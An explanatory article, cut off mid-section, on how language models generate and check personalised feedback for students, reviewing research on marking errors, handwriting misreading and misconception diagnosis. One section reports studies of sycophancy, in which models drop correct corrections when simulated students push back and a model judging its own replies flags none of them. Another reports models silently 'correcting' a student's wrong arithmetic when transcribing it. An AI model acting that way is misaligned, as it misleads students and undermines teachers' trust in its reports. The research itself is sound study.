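# Personalised feedback from language models: how it is made, what it does for learning and where it misleads students

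## What feedback and differentiated instruction are, and how a language model produces feedback

Personalised feedback is information about a student's work that depends on what that student wrote and, in stronger forms, on what the student already knows or needs. Teachers have long given such feedback, and large language models can now give it too. These models are programs that learn the patterns of language from huge amounts of text and generate new text in reply to a request. They can comment on an equation, a paragraph or a piece of code within seconds, for every student in a school at once. It has long been difficult to teach a class whose students differ in what they know, how well they read the language of the lesson and how much help they need. Teaching that plans for these differences is called differentiated instruction, and one question is whether feedback from language models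 could make it easier.

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x + 2) = 18. The student expands the brackets to get 3x + 2 = 18 instead of 3x + 6 = 18, so the final answer is x = 16/3 instead of x = 4. The remaining steps, subtracting 2 and dividing by 3, are correct. What should somebody tell this student?

### What feedback is

Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, define feedback as information from an agent, such as a teacher, a classmate, a book or the learner's own experience, about aspects of a person's performance or understanding. They say its purpose is to reduce the gap between what a student understands now and what the student is meant to understand. Effective feedback, on their account, answers three questions: "Where am I going?" (the goal), "How am I going?" (progress towards it) and "Where to next?" (the step that would bring the student closer). In the algebra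 example, the goal is a value of x that makes the equation true, and the student has made good progress apart from an error in one line. A sensible next step is to put 16/3 back into 3(x + 2), which gives 22 instead of 18, and then look for the line with the error. A student who gets only a red cross beside the answer learns that it is wrong but not what to do next.

Comments also differ in what they are about. "The 2 should be a 6" concerns the task. "The number outside multiplies everything inside the brackets" concerns the process, the method behind this task and others like it. Advice to check an answer by substitution concerns self-regulation, the student's habit of monitoring their own work. Praise such as "You're good at algebra" concerns the student as a person. Hattie and Timperley found praise largely ineffective, which hardly surprised them because it contains so little information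 about the work.

Feedback follows some teaching and a first attempt, and this limits what it can do. According to Hattie and Timperley, it is most powerful when it addresses a faulty interpretation. A student who has never been taught brackets has no knowledge to relate the comment to and needs a lesson instead. Students may accept a comment, change it to suit themselves or reject it, so a good comment does not guarantee learning.

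### How researchers measure its effect

Suppose a school runs a randomised trial by drawing lots among sixty students. Thirty get comments from a language model on their algebra homework, and thirty get only the correct answers. Drawing lots should make the groups similar in ability and motivation, apart from chance differences, so the school can attribute a later difference to the comments. Two weeks later, everyone takes the same unaided test, meaning one without the AI tool. The group that got comments averages 70 points and the other group 66.

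Whether four points is a lot depends on how widely scores vary. This is usually measured by the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of a student's score from the average. If the SD is 10 points in both groups, the effect size is (70 − 66) / 10 = 0.4 SD. If scores are also bell-shaped, the average student in the comment group would score higher than about 66% of the other group. If the comment group had kept the tool during the test, it might have averaged 85, but that score would reflect the students and the tool together and wouldn't show what the students had learned.

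A meta-analysis pools many such results. If a second trial, with 240 students, finds an effect of only 0.1, the plain average of the two trials is 0.25. But larger trials give more precise estimates, and weighting each trial by its size lowers the pooled effect to 0.16. Analysts who expect the true effect to differ from school to school use a random-effects model, which makes the weights more equal. These choices can change a published average considerably. Pellegrini, Pigott and colleagues (2025) reviewed 247 meta-analyses of school programmes in *Exploring the methodological quality of education intervention meta-analyses* and found that few used the statistical methods on which specialists agree.

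The measured effect also depends on the test. In an analysis of 54 effect sizes from 32 studies, Gilbert found effects about 0.14 SD larger on tests the researchers had designed themselves than on independent tests. A more basic problem with research on AI feedback is that many studies hardly measure learning. Çallı and Er (2026), in *When technological momentum overshadows pedagogical alignment*, reviewed 103 studies from higher education and found that most judged feedback quality indirectly, from short interventions and students' opinions of the comments.

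### What feedback did before language models

Hattie and Timperley put the average effect of feedback at 0.79 SD, about twice the 0.40 they took as typical for influences on school achievement. This well-known figure is too high. It counted some studies more than once, included others that did not concern education, and gave every meta-analysis the same weight regardless of size. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) reanalysed the individual studies behind the earlier meta-analyses. Across 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants, it found an average effect of 0.55 SD, or 0.48 without 35 extreme values. The most extreme value came from a meta-analysis of music as a reward, which reported an effect of almost 12 SD for one study.

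Feedback improves performance on average, but it can also do harm. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, pooled 607 effects and found an average gain of 0.41, yet more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Hattie and Timperley give slightly different figures for the same analysis, with an average of 0.38 and 32% of effects negative. In later data from Wisniewski and colleagues, 17% of effects were negative. These percentages are not the chance that a comment will harm a particular student, because they count study results, some of which fall below zero by luck, but harmful feedback is still too common to dismiss.

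In Kluger and DeNisi's data, as tabulated by Hattie and Timperley, feedback that posed little threat to self-esteem had a larger effect size (0.47) than feedback that posed a strong threat (0.08). The effect was also larger on simple tasks (0.55) than on very complex ones (0.03), and larger for feedback from a computer (0.41) than for other feedback (0.23). Computer feedback may have done better because it embarrasses people less, but this comparison isn't enough to establish that.

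The content of the feedback made the largest difference in the newer analysis. Rewards and punishments had an effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which tells students whether they were right and what the right answer is, reached 0.46. What Wisniewski and colleagues call high-information feedback also helps students with how to do the task and how to monitor their own work, and it reached 0.99. That last figure deserves some caution because it rests on 42 effects. Studies with a control group also found smaller effects (0.42) than studies that only compared students before and after (0.63), and half of all the effects date from 1985 or earlier. The 0.99 figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to a chatbot. But the comments that did best in the old studies are the ones that take teachers the most time to write, and a language model can write comments of that form in very little time. Trials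 that test students without the model's help are needed to show whether its comments teach as well.

### Differentiated instruction, and the trouble with thirty students

The most widely used account of differentiated instruction comes from the American education researcher Carol Ann Tomlinson. In a 2000 text, republished by the literacy website Reading Rockets as *What Is Differentiated Instruction?*, she names four things a teacher can vary to suit students' readiness, interests or learning profile: the content, the process by which students make sense of it, the products that show what they have learned, and the learning environment. In an algebra class, one group might model 3(x + 2) with tiles while another moves on to equations with brackets on both sides.

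*Differentiated Instruction in Secondary Education* (Smale-Jacobse, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) includes planning in its definition of differentiated instruction, so it excludes adjustments that a teacher makes on the spot. It also excludes "personalisation" in the sense of students pursuing their own goals. By that definition, an automatic comment on a wrong line of algebra is part of differentiated instruction only when a teacher has decided which students should get which kind of support and uses the comments to provide it.

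The measured effects of differentiated instruction are mostly modest. Deunk, Smale-Jacobse and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Differentiation Practices*, found an average effect of 0.146 SD across 21 studies in primary schools. Grouping children by ability had no overall effect, and its effect on low achievers was negative (−0.195). Programmes in which software tracked progress and suggested work or instruction had a larger effect, at 0.290. However, some of the teachers who used the software had also received training that the comparison teachers had not, so the effect cannot be attributed to the software alone. For secondary schools, Smale-Jacobse and colleagues found only twelve usable studies. The average effect was 0.741, or 0.509 without one outlier, and they warn of severe gaps in the evidence.

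Sorting students into groups is easier than adapting the teaching to each group. Smale-Jacobse and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis in which small groups gained 0.25 SD where teachers adapted their teaching and 0.02 SD where every group got the same lesson. Yet teachers in many countries seldom adapt their teaching, partly because they lack the time. In a fifty-minute lesson, a teacher who never addressed the whole class could give each of thirty students 100 seconds. Writing comments on their homework, at five minutes per student, takes two and a half hours, and a secondary teacher may have five such classes. Grouping does not solve this because, as Deunk and colleagues point out, each additional group leaves less teaching time per group and more time in which students work alone. The teacher also needs an accurate, current view of what each student understands and a suitable task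 for each level.

Training helps somewhat. Teachers find it hard to use regular test data to adjust their teaching for students with academic difficulties. In *Ongoing teacher support for data-based individualization*, a meta-analysis of 26 studies, students gained about 0.31 SD when their teachers had continuing support with this method.

### Software before language models

Computers gave feedback long before 2022. An intelligent tutoring system keeps an explicit model of the skills a student has shown and uses it to pick exercises and hints. For the bracket error, its designers would have foreseen that some students turn 3(x + 2) into 3x + 2, written a rule to recognise this and stored a hint. Automated essay scorers estimated a grade from measurable features of the text, such as vocabulary and grammatical errors, and many added stock advice. The meta-analysis *Automated feedback and writing*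 found a gain of 0.55 SD in writing performance across 20 studies with 2,828 participants. Without adjusting for how well students wrote beforehand, the figure would have been 0.77. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* that the older systems needed a lot of expert input and did not transfer easily to a new subject. A language model can comment on an error that nobody foresaw, but this also means that nobody has checked the comment before the student reads it.

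### How a language model produces one comment

A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of everything before it. It starts from the prompt, which is the text that a student, a teacher or a piece of software submits. The model stores nothing about the student between requests. Products with a "memory" store notes and add them to later prompts. The model can therefore tailor a comment to a student only as far as the prompt describes that student and the work. For the equation, a detailed prompt would contain the following.

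| Part of the prompt | In the example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve 3(x + 2) = 18 and show your working | The model has to infer the question from the working |
| Student's work | Every line, including 3x + 2 = 18 | From 16/3 alone the model has to guess the route |
| Model answer | 3x + 6 = 18, so x = 4 | The model has to solve the problem before it can judge |
| Rubric (the marking criteria) | One mark for removing the brackets, one for isolating x | The model falls back on general standards |
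| Learner information | Age 13; wrote 4(y + 5) as 4y + 5 on Monday | Students with the same working get much the same comment |

The developer also adds instructions, such as to write no more than three sentences and to withhold the answer. Software usually asks the model for several items: a verdict (wrong), a location (the first line), a probable cause (the student multiplied only the x by 3) and a comment addressed to the student. The later items depend on the earlier ones, so if the verdict is mistaken, a fluent and friendly comment will explain a nonexistent error or praise incorrect work.

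Students don't see everything the model generates. The software may show them the comment and keep the probable cause for the teacher, turn the verdict into a coloured mark, or hold everything back until a teacher approves it.

The system that Zhao and colleagues built for a short university-level lesson on designing online courses illustrates how a language model produces feedback. Before the lesson, OpenAI's GPT-5 described every lecture slide, and a second program converted the descriptions and the practice questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The software compared these lists to find the three slides closest to each question. When a student submitted a written answer, the software combined the question, the answer, the three slide descriptions and the researchers' instructions into one prompt, which included no description of the student. GPT-5 returned a score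 of 0, 1 or 2 with a statement, an explanation and some advice. The student saw the score as a colour, along with the text, the best-matching slide and a button that started a spoken explanation. To shorten the wait, the researchers set the model to a low level of reasoning, and they acknowledge that this sacrificed some depth for speed.

Giving a model more context does not by itself make it comment as a teacher would. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, gave six models nearly everything the teacher had: the assignment, the rubric, the full essay, the draft number and, for later drafts, the earlier feedback. One student had written a paragraph about the musicals and television series that she and her twin were obsessed with. The teacher liked the details but asked what central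 idea they served and who the essay was for. Google's Gemini 2 Flash pointed out, fairly, that too many sentences began with "I love". The small model Mistral 7B asked for more specific details, though the paragraph already had plenty. Only the teacher addressed the essay's overall direction. None of the six models matched how teachers changed their focus between drafts and between students. All six are much older than the best models of late 2026, so the result is better evidence about what to look for in a comment than about what current models can do.

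### Three degrees of personalisation

"Personalised" feedback can mean different things. In the simplest form, a comment depends only on the student's answer. For multiple-choice questions, Zhao and colleagues had a comment generated in advance for each option, so everyone who chose the same option read the same text. Such comments are more specific than a general remark to the class, and they may be enough for many errors.

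A comment can also depend on the student's knowledge over time, which requires a record of earlier work. Somebody has to decide whether that record contains every past answer or a summary such as "drops the second term when removing brackets, three times out of four". Older tutoring systems calculated such summaries from an explicit model of skills. A developer using a language model can use the same kind of summary, or paste past work into the prompt and leave the model to find the pattern. Almousa and colleagues take a modest step in this direction by including the draft number and earlier comments in their prompts.

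Finally, a comment can depend on stated traits, such as age, first language, a disability or an interest in football. These are easy to type into a prompt, and the resulting text often looks very personal, but they provide no evidence about the error. An interest in football will change the story the model puts around the algebra, but it doesn't explain why the 6 went missing. Some traits do affect whether a student can use a comment at all, and testing is needed to find out which ones merit a different comment.

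### One wrong line, three students

The line 3x + 2 = 18 looks the same whoever wrote it. Suitable feedback does not.

One student may have removed the brackets correctly in the last eight exercises. The error is then most likely a slip by somebody who knows the rule, and explaining the rule would waste the student's time. A short comment is enough: "Put 16/3 back into the original equation. Do you get 18? If not, compare your first line with the question." The student finds the error without help and practises a check that will catch other slips too.

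Another student wrote 4(y + 5) as 4y + 5 on Monday and 2(a + 3) as 2a + 3 on Tuesday. The better guess here is a misconception, a stable belief that the number outside the brackets multiplies only the term next to it. If this student looks at the first line again, it will still seem right. The comment has to lead the student to work out a result that contradicts the belief: "Try x = 1 in 3(x + 2) and then in 3x + 2. Are the results equal? Now picture three bags, each with x marbles and 2 more. How many extra marbles are there altogether?" The two expressions give 9 and 5, and the bags hold 6 extra marbles. Hattie and Timperley say feedback is most powerful when it addresses faulty interpretations like this one.

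Knowing that a student is still learning English does not show whether they understand brackets or share the misconception. But a student who can do the algebra might not understand "expand", "term" or "compare your first line with the question". If there is no earlier work to go by, a suitable comment would use symbols and short sentences: "Look at line 1. 3(x + 2) = (x + 2) + (x + 2) + (x + 2). How many x? What is 2 + 2 + 2? Write line 1 again." The wording is easier, but the student still has to do the mathematics. If the student repeats the error in the next exercise, they also need the test with x = 1, in equally plain words.

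## Deciding whether the student's work is right

All three comments on the line 3x + 2 = 18 are based on the assumption that the line is wrong. A person or program has to check this first, and checking can be harder for a language model than doing the algebra.

### Why checking differs from solving

A model can solve 3(x + 2) = 18 by whichever method is most familiar, but to check a student's solution it has to follow the method the student used. A student who divides both sides by 3 to get x + 2 = 6, without expanding the brackets, is right. Another student may make two mistakes that cancel out and reach x = 4 through incorrect working. Checking is also harder when the question is ambiguous. For example, both 4 and −4 may be acceptable answers to a question asking for the difference between 3 and 7. In handwritten work, a hurried 4 can look like a 9.

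Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, measured how much an unfamiliar solution method affects a model's marking. They used linear equations because ordinary software can check every line exactly. A standard solution of 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 begins by subtracting 2x from both sides. An unusual one might first double everything to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, which is pointless but valid. Three small models with downloadable weights wrongly rejected 2–8% of the correct standard solutions and 76–85% of the correct unusual ones. Across all the unusual solutions, including those with errors, the models identified the first wrong line, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 14–24% of cases. These models are far weaker than the best of late 2026, and few students would take some of the unusual steps in the test. But a school that tries out a checker only on textbook solutions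 will not discover this weakness.

Being able to solve a problem helps a model check a solution to it. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 problems and, separately, look for the first error in a worked solution to each. Both models were 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate at checking solutions to problems they had solved than to those they had not. The overall scores are less informative because the worked solutions did not come from students and the scoring was very strict. In a question about tan 315°, for example, GPT-4 found exactly the right mistake but got no credit because it gave the wrong step number.

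### False alarms and missed errors

A checker can mark correct work as wrong (a false alarm) or accept wrong work as right (a missed error). A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each mistake happens, which matters because the two mistakes affect different students.

Suppose a hypothetical checker catches 90% of wrong steps and accepts 95% of right ones. Two students each submit 1,000 steps over a term. One gets 10% wrong and the other gets 50% wrong.

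| Per 1,000 steps | Student with 10% wrong | Student with 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps criticised | 90 | 450 |
| Wrong steps approved (missed errors) | 10 | 50 |
| Right steps approved | 855 | 475 |
| Right steps criticised (false alarms) | 45 | 25 |
| False share of all criticisms | 45 of 135 (33%) | 25 of 475 (5%) |
| Wrong share of all approved steps | 10 of 865 (1%) | 50 of 525 (9.5%) |

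A third of the criticisms that the stronger student receives are false. Nearly all of the criticisms that the weaker student receives are correct, but almost one in ten of that student's steps that the checker approves is wrong. So the same checker misleads strong students mainly through false criticism and weak students mainly through false reassurance. Warning the whole class to be suspicious of criticism would be good advice for the stronger student but bad advice for the weaker one.

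No single level of strictness suits both students, because a stricter checker harms the weaker student less but the stronger student more. If the checker now catches 95% of wrong steps but accepts only 90% of right ones, the share of the weaker student's approved steps that are wrong falls from 9.5% to about 5%. The share of the criticisms the stronger student receives that are false rises from 33% to 49%.

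The example also assumes that the checker is equally good with both students' work. Real models often do worse on work that contains mistakes.

### Reading the page

Many students work on paper, so a model has to read their handwriting before it can judge the mathematics. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with course instructors on 600 photographed answers from two university courses. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the instructors on about 95% of individual marking criteria, and 87% of its errors came from misreading the photograph rather than misapplying the criteria. It gave undeserved credit two and a half times as often as it withheld earned credit. When one photograph was sideways, it transcribed a correct answer that the student had not written.

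Misreading can favour the student partly because models can do the arithmetic. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, assembled false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from real handwritten digits and asked models to copy them out. Sometimes a model wrote 333, the correct product, which removed the error that a marker needs to see. GPT-6 Luna did this in 3.4% of readings, almost eight times as often as its ordinary confusions between digits would predict. Claude Opus 5.5 did it in 1.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol did it in 1.1%, too rarely for the researchers to rule out ordinary misreading. Ten models with downloadable weights could read a digit as written when asked for that digit alone, yet change it when they copied the whole equation. When the researchers typed the equations instead, these models corrected at most 0.7% of them.

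Models show a similar bias towards the expected answer in school mathematics. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, tested eleven models from 2025 on 2,030 handwritten or hand-drawn answers by pupils. Every model described work with errors less accurately than correct work. The gap remained among answers to the same problem and after a researcher redrew 336 answers neatly, so neither harder problems nor messy images explained it. In four models examined more closely, roughly three in ten of the wrong descriptions of work with errors matched what pupils with correct answers had done.

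The models did worst when asked whether the work was right and what was wrong with it. Some reported errors that were not there and others missed real ones, with no consistent pattern even among models from the same company. Giving the models a teacher's written description of the picture helped, but these questions remained harder than the rest, so reading the picture better would not be enough to solve the problem.

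### Checking against the teacher's solution

If a teacher supplies the answer, the model does not have to solve the problem itself. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, tested this at the University of Munich, where 70 students in an introductory statistics course took a mock exam online. For each of 38 tasks, the platform sent GPT-4 the question, the instructor's solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer. A researcher who also grades the real exam then read all 2,389 comments, and a colleague checked the ones with suspected errors. They found errors in 167 comments, or 7%. They counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student, including a wrong German word, but the colleague did not reread the remaining comments, so the count excludes any errors the researcher missed.

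Errors were more common in feedback to the students who most needed help. About 11% of comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of comments on right answers.

The errors were also concentrated in a few tasks. Thirteen tasks had none, while two produced 64 of the 167. In one of these, the exam had introduced a new table partway through a series of questions, and GPT-4 kept using the old one. In the other, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, and GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. An instructor who reads a sample of comments on each task before releasing them could catch such repeated errors.

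The instructor's solution caused some false alarms. Ten students correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income went with 0.3021 euros more spent on holidays. The solution gave "30 cents", and the comments marked all ten wrong. Another task asked for chi-squared, a measure of how strongly two categories are related. The course had taught two valid methods for calculating it, and fourteen comments gave the formula from the instructor's solution but explained the other method.

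Models newer than GPT-4 have made similar mistakes. In one task used by Levine and colleagues, the marking criteria explicitly allowed both a vector and its negative, but GPT-5.1 sometimes rejected the negative.

### Proofs

A statement can have many correct proofs, and experts often disagree about how serious a gap in a proof is. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that comments on first-year students' proofs and is now used at Imperial College London. In the system's most reliable form, the model first writes a mark scheme for the question, then uses it in a second request to comment on the student's proof.

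The researchers tested the system on 65 solutions written by three experienced students, who included some deliberate mistakes. Asking experts to judge the comments from every version of the system would have taken too long, so the researchers measured quality indirectly. A second model read each comment without seeing the student's proof and inferred a mark from 0 to 5. If the comments conveyed the right verdicts, the inferred marks should rise and fall with the marks given by humans. The researchers repeated this with five models and ranked each version of the system by its worst result.

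The best version, which used GPT-4.1, reached a correlation of 0.57 with the human marks, where 1 would mean that the two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly. The marks of two human markers had a correlation of only 0.49 with each other and were identical for fewer than a third of the solutions. By correlation, the system did about as well as a human marker. Its higher figure doesn't show that it did better, because the sample is small, the researchers had used about half of it to develop their prompts, and they compared the system with marks the two humans had agreed on after reviewing their disagreements.

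The models did much worse on five harder tests. GPT-4.1 failed all five, and o4-mini and GPT-5 did well on two each. In one test, the student had to prove that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes, and gave a correct and unusually simple solution. GPT-4.1 criticised it and suggested a proof that relied on there being infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 6, but 3 is the only such prime. o4-mini accepted the student's simpler argument, although its expected solution used an advanced theorem.

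Another question was how much of a secret key an eavesdropper could learn from a "hash" of its first 1,000 binary digits. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that can't be turned back into the original digits. But public information narrows these digits down to about 65,000 possibilities, so the eavesdropper can find them by testing each possibility against the hash. All three models approved the tempting but wrong answer, that the eavesdropper learns nothing, and rejected a correct one, because their own answer was wrong.

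### Essays

Essays have no answer key, so a model's marks can only be checked against examiners' judgement. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (May 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. The researchers tried prompts ranging from a single sentence to a full rubric with the expected spread of marks. They chose the best prompt for each model using a fifth of the essays, then used it on all of them. The models matched the examiners' degree class, one of five broad bands, for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of those from Nottingham and 35% of those from Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers suspect that the results differed because the range of marks was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan.

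The models tended to give marks nearer the middle of the range than the examiners did. When examiners gave 75 out of 100, every model gave several points less on average, and when examiners gave 50, every model gave several points more. The best students would therefore get too little credit and the weakest too much reassurance, much as in the invented example, though for a different reason. The models also rewarded length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences more than the examiners did.

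Part of this pull towards the middle may come from the examiners. Human marks contain some luck, so essays with very high marks include some that had a generous examiner, and a second examiner, like the models, would probably mark them a little lower on average. The luck can be considerable. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), two lecturers independently re-marked undergraduate exam answers, and agreement between human markers averaged only 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The Cambridge-led team used marks that had gone through the universities' moderation, which should reduce the luck but not remove it. Luck does not explain why the models favoured long essays.

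Checking the marks with another model would do little to expose these habits, because the three models' marks agreed with each other much more than with the examiners' marks. Each model also gave the same or similar marks when it graded an essay again.

### Where solving has outrun checking

In school mathematics on paper, models are clearly better at solving problems than at checking students' answers. Models that can easily multiply 37 by 9 still fail to report that a student got it wrong, and some of the models that Lucy and colleagues tested answered yes-or-no questions about correctness barely better than chance. The small models in Mazdarani and Toxtli's experiment show a similar weakness in typed algebra.

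The three models in the Imperial stress tests could not check answers to the hard problems because they could not solve them. Stronger solvers should do better, and those three models are now well behind the best. Little gap remains on some routine university questions. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the instructors on 99% of marking criteria for two of Levine and colleagues' five questions. Comparing solving with marking hardly makes sense for essays, because writing a good essay and grading someone else's are different skills.

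No audit has yet tested the strongest models of late 2026 on ordinary students' complete answers. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama included models from this autumn, but they tested only copying, which is the first part of checking.

### What reduces the errors

**Solutions and mark schemes.** A reference solution gives the model the expected result but not every acceptable way of reaching it, as the euro and cents case shows. A mark scheme helps in a similar way. In the Imperial tests, writing one first raised the typical worst-case correlation across eight models from 0.38 to 0.46, compared with asking for feedback directly, although GPT-4o did slightly better without one. But if the scheme is wrong, every comment based on it is likely to be wrong. In the live version at Imperial, a model therefore writes the solutions in advance, which makes a stronger model affordable and lets a teacher correct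 a solution once for every student who attempts the question.

When Gohr and colleagues ran their system on the course's own sample solutions, most of the unfounded objections arose because the language model lacked information about which earlier results students could use or how the course numbered its axioms. A teacher can add this information to the prompt in a few minutes, and doing so mainly prevents unfounded objections.

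A developer can have the model analyse the student's work in one request and write the comment in another. One version of the Imperial system did this with GPT-5 and performed very well on four of the five stress tests. But when other models inferred marks from its comments on the ordinary homework, the correlation with human marks ranged from 0.04 to 0.55, depending on which model read the comments, so a careful analysis evidently does not guarantee a clear comment.

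**Voting and extra training**

Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict removes random errors but not errors the model repeats across attempts. With seven attempts, GPT-OSS 20B, one of the models Mazdarani and Toxtli tested, accepted 19% of the valid but unusual solutions instead of 24%. Extra training on worked examples with explanations raised its acceptance rate to 95%, but also made it more lenient with bad work. When a wrong step led to a correct final answer, the trained model noticed the problem in 57% of cases, down from 72%.

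*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) compared the marks given by models including ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro with an instructor's marks on seven discrete mathematics questions. The models marked too strictly with the first prompt, and telling them to give partial credit more freely brought their marks closer to the instructor's in every model family. But a more lenient checker can also miss more errors, so a teacher should test both how closely its marks match the teacher's own and how many errors it misses.

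Some checks don't rely on a language model. Ordinary software can confirm that each line of a linear equation has the same solution as the line before, or run a student's program on test inputs. These checks are very reliable within their limits, though a program that passes ten tests may fail the eleventh. Proof assistants such as Lean offer almost complete certainty, provided that somebody has translated the claim and the proof into a formal language. Gohr and colleagues explain that few mathematics courses use proof assistants because they require more detail than even professional mathematicians write, give no credit for a promising but incomplete idea, and cannot check whether a student has turned a word problem into the right equation. A language model could do the translating, but it might correct the student's mistake without saying so, as happened with 37 × 9.

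### When the student insists

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer to agree with the student, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Check My Work?* (2025) measured how a student's suggestion affects models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy usually fell when the student suggested a wrong option. Models changed their answers on as many as 10–20% of questions, typically to an option the student had mentioned.

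Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested whether models keep correcting a student who pushes back. They wrote short tutoring dialogues around misconceptions in six subjects, from mathematics to biology. A simulated student states the misconception, the model replies, and the student pushes back by citing an authority ("my notes say I'm right"), asking not to be corrected ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"), or defending the mistake with advanced jargon that does not fit the lesson. The researchers judged that in about 14% of 4,529 dialogues, the model's second reply did not correct the misconception.

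GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way at almost the same overall rate but had different weaknesses. GPT-5.2 gave way most often to emotional appeals (18%) and to authority (17%), and less often to jargon (8%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way most often to jargon (18%), then to authority (15%) and emotional appeals (9%). How confident the student sounded made little difference to GPT-5.2.

These replies are hard to judge because a kind correction can look like polite agreement with the student's mistake. The researchers first used the same two models as judges. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, although the final count included 322 of them. The researchers themselves settled the disagreements between the judges. When they reread 98 replies that both judges had passed, they found that the model had given way in 10 of them, so the true rate may be higher than 14%. However, every dialogue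 contained pressure and only the second reply counted, so some of the counted replies may come from models that had accepted the misconception from the start. No real students took part, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in class or whether it affects learning.

When a student objects to a verdict, the model should check the work again and change the verdict only if the mathematics supports the student, however upset or certain the student sounds. Never changing the verdict would also be a mistake, because the stronger student in the invented example would be right to object to a third of the criticisms.

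## Finding out what the student misunderstood

A model can correctly mark the line 3x + 2 = 18 as wrong without diagnosing the thinking that led the student to write it, so its feedback can still be unhelpful.

### Four ways to write the same line

Students could turn 3(x + 2) into 3x + 2 for at least four reasons. Some know the rule and slipped. Some believe that the number outside the brackets multiplies only the first term inside, and others believe that it multiplies only the letter. Some don't know what brackets mean and multiply before they add. Two short follow-up questions would probably show which reason applies to each student.

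| Why the student wrote 3x + 2 | Answer to "Expand 3(2 + x)" | Answer to "Work out 3(4 + 2)" | Suitable comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 6 + 3x | 18 | Put your answer back into the original equation |
| Multiplies only the first term | 6 + x | 18 | Compare 3(x + 2) with 3x + 2 when x = 1 |
| Multiplies only the letter | 2 + 3x | 18 | Picture three bags, each with x marbles and 2 more, and count the extra marbles |
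| Ignores the brackets | 6 + x | 14 | What do the brackets tell you to do first? |

Most students who make the middle two errors would still get 18, because with plain numbers they can add inside the brackets before multiplying. A student who ignores brackets would get 14. Testing x = 1 would not help this student, who would get 5 for both expressions and conclude that they are equal.

Seeing more of the student's work also helps a model tell a slip from a misconception, and even one more exercise can help a lot. In an invented example, half of the students who make this error have a misconception and repeat the error in 90% of similar exercises, while the other half slip in 10% of them. A second error raises the probability of a misconception from 50% to 90%, and a third raises it to almost 99%. If the student gets the second exercise right, the probability falls to 10%.

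Wrong answers to word problems can be just as ambiguous. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, had Claude Sonnet 4 invent up to twelve explanations for each of about 2,200 wrong answers. Other models then removed explanations that seemed unrealistic for a seventh-grader, did not lead to the wrong answer or repeated another explanation. At least one explanation remained for 1,848 of the wrong answers, and 53% of these had two or more. However, no pupils took part and a language model produced the wrong answers, so the 53% does not show how often pupils' errors are ambiguous.

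### Right answers that hide a misconception

A student who thinks that 0.35 is larger than 0.2 because 35 is larger than 2 will get that comparison right, but will also think that 0.35 is larger than 0.4. To find such a misconception early, a model has to read the student's explanation even when the answer is correct.

*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested whether language models can detect the misconceptions behind some students' right answers, using written explanations from Eedi, a British mathematics platform. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found 83.6% of these misconceptions and accepted 94.0% of sound explanations. Two Llama models with downloadable weights found about as many misconceptions but accepted only 55–68% of the sound explanations. Giving Gemini more time to reason made it slightly less accurate overall.

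Misconceptions hidden behind right answers are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct diagnoses even when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. In *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), which also used Eedi data, 61 right answers came with faulty reasoning and 2,221 with sound reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash identified 43 of the 61 misconceptions, but it also reported a misconception in 8.9% of the sound explanations, or about 198, so more than four in five of its reports were false.

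The model in this test could also return "needs clarification" instead of a diagnosis. It did this for 11 of the 61 students with faulty reasoning (18%) and for roughly 17% of those with sound reasoning. Students who understand the topic lose little by answering one more question, but explaining a misconception they don't have could confuse them.

### What teachers and models wrote about the same answers

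*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared teachers' comments with those of three inexpensive models. The comparison used JorGPT, a public dataset of 3,041 answers that 79 students at a Spanish university gave to 50 open-ended computer science questions. Teachers had graded each answer from 0 to 10 and commented on it. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had also graded and commented on each answer, using the question and the teacher's ideal answer.

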